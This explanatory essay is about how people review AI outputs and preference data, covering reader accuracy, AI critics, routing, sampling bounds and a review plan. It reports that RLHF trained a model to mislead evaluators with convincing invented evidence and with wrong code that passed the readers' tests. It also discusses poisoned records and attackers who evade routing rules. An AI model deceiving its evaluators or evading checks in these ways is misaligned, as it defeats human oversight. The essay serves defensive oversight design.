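People often accept wrong answers that sound right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked 35 freelancers to judge answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, with three minutes per answer. Ten students judged programs, which they could run, with ten minutes per program. Both groups saw output from a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people are expected to approve of. The table shows how often each group accepted wrong output.

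| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The training barely improved the share of correct answers, but it made the model's invented evidence more convincing. It also made the model's wrong programs harder to read and more likely to pass the few tests the students wrote.

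In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later questioned the training setup. They found that the reward models were never given the passages, so these models could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. In 86–88% of cases, the extract given to the main model was too short to contain the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model in one of the three setups, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers.

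The 2024 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training makes models misleading. It is better evidence about readers, who did accept those answers. Even before RLHF, they accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers about passages. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about a quarter of an hour to read, so readers could do little more than skim it in the three minutes they had.

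Specialist material is also difficult. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions from nine tests to more than 420 people without special expertise. By majority vote, they got 61% right on long passages, 44% on graduate-level science and 13% on an even harder academic exam. On the same three tests, GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, got 81%, 68% and 19%. Specialists would do better in their own subjects, so it matters who reads which record. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a preference dataset with three to five annotators per pair, required annotators to have a relevant degree for science, work experience for code and fluency for each language.

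Readers may also defer to a machine's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten emissions tables from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the written rules about what to count. Everyone saw a suggested figure, so we can't tell from these rates whether people missed errors because they deferred to the AI or because the errors were hard to spot. But people with a more favourable view of AI missed more errors, which suggests deference. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect.

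Some participants had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer than the others did. A review form should therefore make it as easy to report a fault as to approve a record.

Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. Noticing an error often didn't change what they did. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the judge was wrong, and 17% where it was right.

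Fatigue probably makes all of this worse, but these studies don't measure it. Beck and colleagues found that people spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each later one. They may have got quicker with practice, and because everyone saw the same three tables first, those tables may just have taken longer to check. A developer can test for fatigue by hiding known faults early and late in each session and comparing how many the readers catch at each point.

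### What AI critics add

An AI critic is a language model that points out possible errors in an answer. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained mostly on code with deliberately inserted bugs. In one example, a program meant to open only files inside the folder "/safedir" checks whether a file's path starts with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get past the check with a similarly named folder.

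CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took a median of about fifty minutes to review each answer. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. They note that better reviewers surely exist, but these contractors were the people who supplied OpenAI's training data.

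The critic in OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* also reported bugs that weren't there. When contractors started from its comments and could edit or delete them, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false claims. They often deleted comments but rarely added any, so they probably helped mainly by filtering the critic's work. A second contractor preferred these joint reviews to reviews written without the critic more than 60% of the time.

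Whether an AI's work helps a reader can depend on how much of it the reader sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check single sentences written by Google's Gemini. They tested several kinds of help on sentences where an AI checker was unsure.

Readers who saw the checker's search results and selected quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for readers without help. On the sentences it had misjudged, they did no worse than readers without help. Readers who also saw its reasoning and verdict were right on 86% of the sentences it had judged correctly, but they did significantly worse than unaided readers on those it had misjudged.

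In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing them the reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate than they were when working alone. Developers therefore need to test the assistance again as readers gain experience.

A shared critique can also make readers agree for the wrong reason. In a small test in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A test on one paper can't establish that the critique caused the convergence, but a rise in kappa after readers start using the same critic may not mean that they have become more accurate. It would be sensible to have readers record a verdict before they see the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite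 earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance.

### How much a random sample can show

If a share *f* of the records is faulty, the chance that *n* random records include no faulty ones is

(1 − f)^n

Setting this to 5% and solving for *f* gives roughly 3/*n*. So if someone reads 300 random records and none is faulty, we can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. Finding one faulty record raises the bound to 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%. The bound hardly depends on the size of the dataset, but 1% of 100,000 records is still 1,000 faulty ones.

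All of this assumes that the reader recognises every fault. If readers catch only 44% of faults, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, finding none in 300 records gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the fault rate.

Random reading is a poor way to find planted records. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 records in a dataset of a million. The chance of meeting at least one in 1,000 random records is

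1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,000 = 22%

A 95% chance requires reading about 12,000 records. That would take 480 hours at 25 records an hour, which is about the fastest average in the fact-checking study.

The reader must also recognise a planted record, which may look ordinary on its own. For example, a reader could easily accept one answer recommending an obscure investment fund and become suspicious only after seeing a second that recommends the same fund. A reader needs to read about 19,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing at least two of the 250 planted ones, and must still remember the first on reaching the second.

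### Choosing records for review

Routing means using a rule to decide which records people read. A rough way to compare rules is to estimate the value of each minute of reading:

value per minute = chance of a fault × chance that the reader catches it × harm prevented / minutes per record

| Rule | What it is good for | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample | Estimating the overall fault rate, including faults nobody expected | Rare faults |
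| Checkers disagree | Unclear rules, value judgements and borderline cases | Mistakes that the checkers share |
| Low confidence | Records that a checker finds difficult | Confident mistakes |
| High stakes | Faults that could do serious harm | Harm from innocent-looking subjects |
| Rare topics | Subjects that a random sample barely reaches | Faults in common subjects |

Confidence is a good way to choose what people should read when it picks out records that people judge better than the machine. In the fact-checking study, the AI checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed with the majority. Jain and colleagues sent people the 280 of the 1,918 sentences that had confidence of 62% or less.

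| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI checker alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People judged the 280 without help | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People judged the 280 with search results and quotations | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The human figures are majority votes, so several people had to read each of those sentences. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which makes the gain look slightly larger than it would on new data.

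The same approach barely helped on the broader set of tests. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more right answers out of 952, which is too small to rule out chance. People were right where GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and its confidence didn't indicate which ones. On the questions where it was least confident, it got 37.7% right and unaided people got 28.4%, so sending those questions to similar readers would lower accuracy.

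When the AI tried to detect deception, its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. People tended to notice warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. A developer could therefore send suspicious records to people or to the AI based on the kind of deception they might contain, regardless of the AI's confidence.

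Disagreement between checkers is a good way to find records that the instructions don't settle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* leaves pairs out of reward-model training if even the three closest annotators disagree widely. This saves experts' time, but it can remove value judgements along with careless labels. Someone should read at least a few of the discarded pairs to see which of the two they contain.

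A model can also pick out labels that look wrong, as in Google's audit of HH-RLHF. *ACT as Human* (2025) compared this with random selection for correcting image labels, using the same amount of human review. When GPT-4o chose the images from a set of about 50,000, people rechecked 2,805 labels that were already correct, compared with 4,866 when the choice was random. On a set of about 8,000 car pictures, the difference was much smaller, with 594 compared with 704.

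A classifier used to send high-stakes records to experts only needs to identify the subject roughly. For example, Llama Guard flags too much sound financial advice to be a good filter, but it could still find financial advice for an expert to read. Rare topics need their own quota because a random sample of 400 records will usually contain none on a topic that makes up 0.1% of the data.

### Sending a few preference pairs to people

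*RLTHF* tests whether people can label a small share of preference pairs without losing quality. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used this procedure:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and scores both answers in each pair. If it scores the chosen answer only slightly higher, or lower, the label is doubtful.
3. Software flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label the next most doubtful pairs.
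4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, together with the AI labels that look most reliable.
5. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

People labelled 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, a set of Reddit summaries. Agreement with human labels on separate test pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. The next table shows how often models trained on each set of labels beat the same model before preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

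| Labels used for training | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| *RLTHF*, with people on 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labelling clearly did better than the same amount of random labelling. It also did better than full human labelling, and Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues think this is because it removed noisy and biased labels.

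However, the human labels came from the existing datasets. Nobody labelled the doubtful pairs specifically for this experiment, and people may be least reliable on those pairs. The 89.6% agreement on HH-RLHF is also far above the roughly 69% that models reached on the original test labels in Google's audit. The models differed, but the labels in this experiment may also have been cleaner or easier to predict. The results justify a trial of targeted labelling, but don't show that 6% is enough for another dataset.

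### Why some of the sample must stay random

Routed records can't be used to estimate the fault rate of the whole dataset, because the rule picked them for being unusual. They also leave out every fault that doesn't trigger the rule. In the fact-checking study, the published accuracies imply that the AI checker misjudged about 236 sentences. About 111 were among the 280 sent to people. The other 125 were among the sentences it labeled with confidence, which weren't sent to people, so even perfect readers would have missed more than half of its mistakes.

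Checking a random sample of the confident group would reveal that problem. *RLTHF* includes a small check of this kind. Before the first round, people look at a sample of the most reliable-looking labels, less than 0.1% of the data, to make sure GPT-4o's labels broadly match what they want.

Random reading is also harder for an attacker to avoid. Someone who knows the routing rule can write records that every checker passes with high confidence, but can't keep them out of a random sample.

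### The *RSI-Prime* audit as a model

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Prime*, provide a good protocol for the random part. Their dataset contains 350 transcripts in which AI agents train other models. Language models identified the decisions in each transcript, sorted them by type and graded their quality, which produced 90,738 decision records. The researchers audited these as follows:

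1. Draw 400 records at random.
2. Show each one to two reviewers, with the original messages and the AI's labels and reasons.
3. Have both reviewers independently accept or reject three things: the identification of the decision, its type and its quality grade.
4. Send disagreements to a third reviewer.
5. Report the acceptance rate after step 4, and the agreement and kappa from before it.

The first two reviewers disagreed on only three of the 400 quality grades, and kappa was 0.87. After the third reviewer's decisions, the reviewers had accepted 390 grades, or 97.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unacceptable grades runs from about 1.2% to 4.5%, which corresponds to roughly 1,100 to 4,100 records in the whole dataset.

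The main weakness is that both reviewers saw the AI's grade and reasons before judging them. The high agreement could mean the grades were good, the reviewers deferred to them, or both. Having the reviewers grade each decision before seeing the AI's grade would help separate these explanations, as would hiding some deliberately wrong grades in the sample. The third reviewer also never saw records on which the first two made the same mistake.

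Zheng and colleagues point out that the audit can't estimate how many decisions the AI missed, because it samples only the ones the AI found. Finding the omissions would require reading random stretches of the original transcripts. Similarly, an audit of the final preference pairs can't detect good pairs that a filter wrongly deleted.

### A plan for 100,000 pairs and 200 hours

Suppose a developer has 100,000 preference pairs and 200 hours of expert time. The pairs have already passed the program checks, and the developer has measured the LLM judges' error rates. The time per pair, the allocation and the limits in this plan are assumptions for illustration.

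If an expert needs five minutes per pair, 200 hours allow 2,400 readings. That rate of 12 pairs an hour is plausible for short conversations, since people in the fact-checking study averaged about 13 to 25 single sentences an hour, but it is far too fast for code. OpenAI's contractors took fifty minutes per answer, and at that rate 200 hours would cover only 240 answers. A generated research task with its grading script can take over an hour.

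| Use of time (all figures assumed) | Pairs | Readers per pair | Hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trying out and discussing the instructions | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Random sample | 400 | 2 | 67 |
| Known faults hidden in the random sample | 60 | 2 | 10 |
| Third reader for disagreements, at ten minutes each | 60 | 1 | 10 |
| Pairs on which LLM judges disagree | 300 | 1 | 25 |
| High-stakes subjects | 240 | 1 | 20 |
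| Rare topics | 180 | 1 | 15 |
| Pairs with low judge confidence | 120 | 1 | 10 |
| Reserve | | | 33 |

Readers don't know which pairs contain hidden faults, and they record a verdict before seeing any AI critique. The third reader first decides whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or a value judgement. Value judgements go to whoever has the authority to settle them and don't count as faults.

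The developer also has to decide before the reading starts what would stop training. Here, a serious fault is a chosen answer that could injure someone or cost them a lot of money if they followed it, and the developer will tolerate a rate of up to 1.5%. Any of these results stops training:

- **Two or more serious faults in the random sample.** One fault in 400 gives an upper bound of 1.2%, or 1.5% if readers catch 80% of faults. Two give a bound of 2.0% at the same catch rate.
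- **Fewer than 48 of the 60 hidden faults caught.** The readers are then missing too much for the first rule to work, so the developer has to improve the instructions or find other readers.
- **Wrong labels that lean one way.** If 40 of the 400 labels are wrong but follow no pattern, training can probably tolerate them. If 30 of those 40 favour the longer answer, the model may learn to prefer length.
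- **Three or more pairs with the same unexplained oddity,** such as a recommendation of the same obscure fund. Training waits until someone has traced where they came from.

The first rule will often stop a dataset that is good enough. If the true rate of serious faults is 0.5% and readers catch 80% of them, the sample will still turn up two or more nearly half the time. The reserve would then pay for two experts to read about 200 more random pairs. If they find no more serious faults, the total is two in about 600, the bound falls to 1.3%, and training can go ahead. (Taking a second look makes the 95% confidence slightly overstated.)

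Sixty hidden faults also give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If readers catch 48, the true rate could plausibly be between 68% and 89%. The estimate is useful only if the hidden faults are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

The plan offers little protection against a careful attacker. If someone had planted 25 of the 100,000 pairs, the random sample would have about a 10% chance of including at least one. Using all 2,400 readings on different random pairs would raise that chance to 45%, but then no pair would have a second reader to catch what the first missed.
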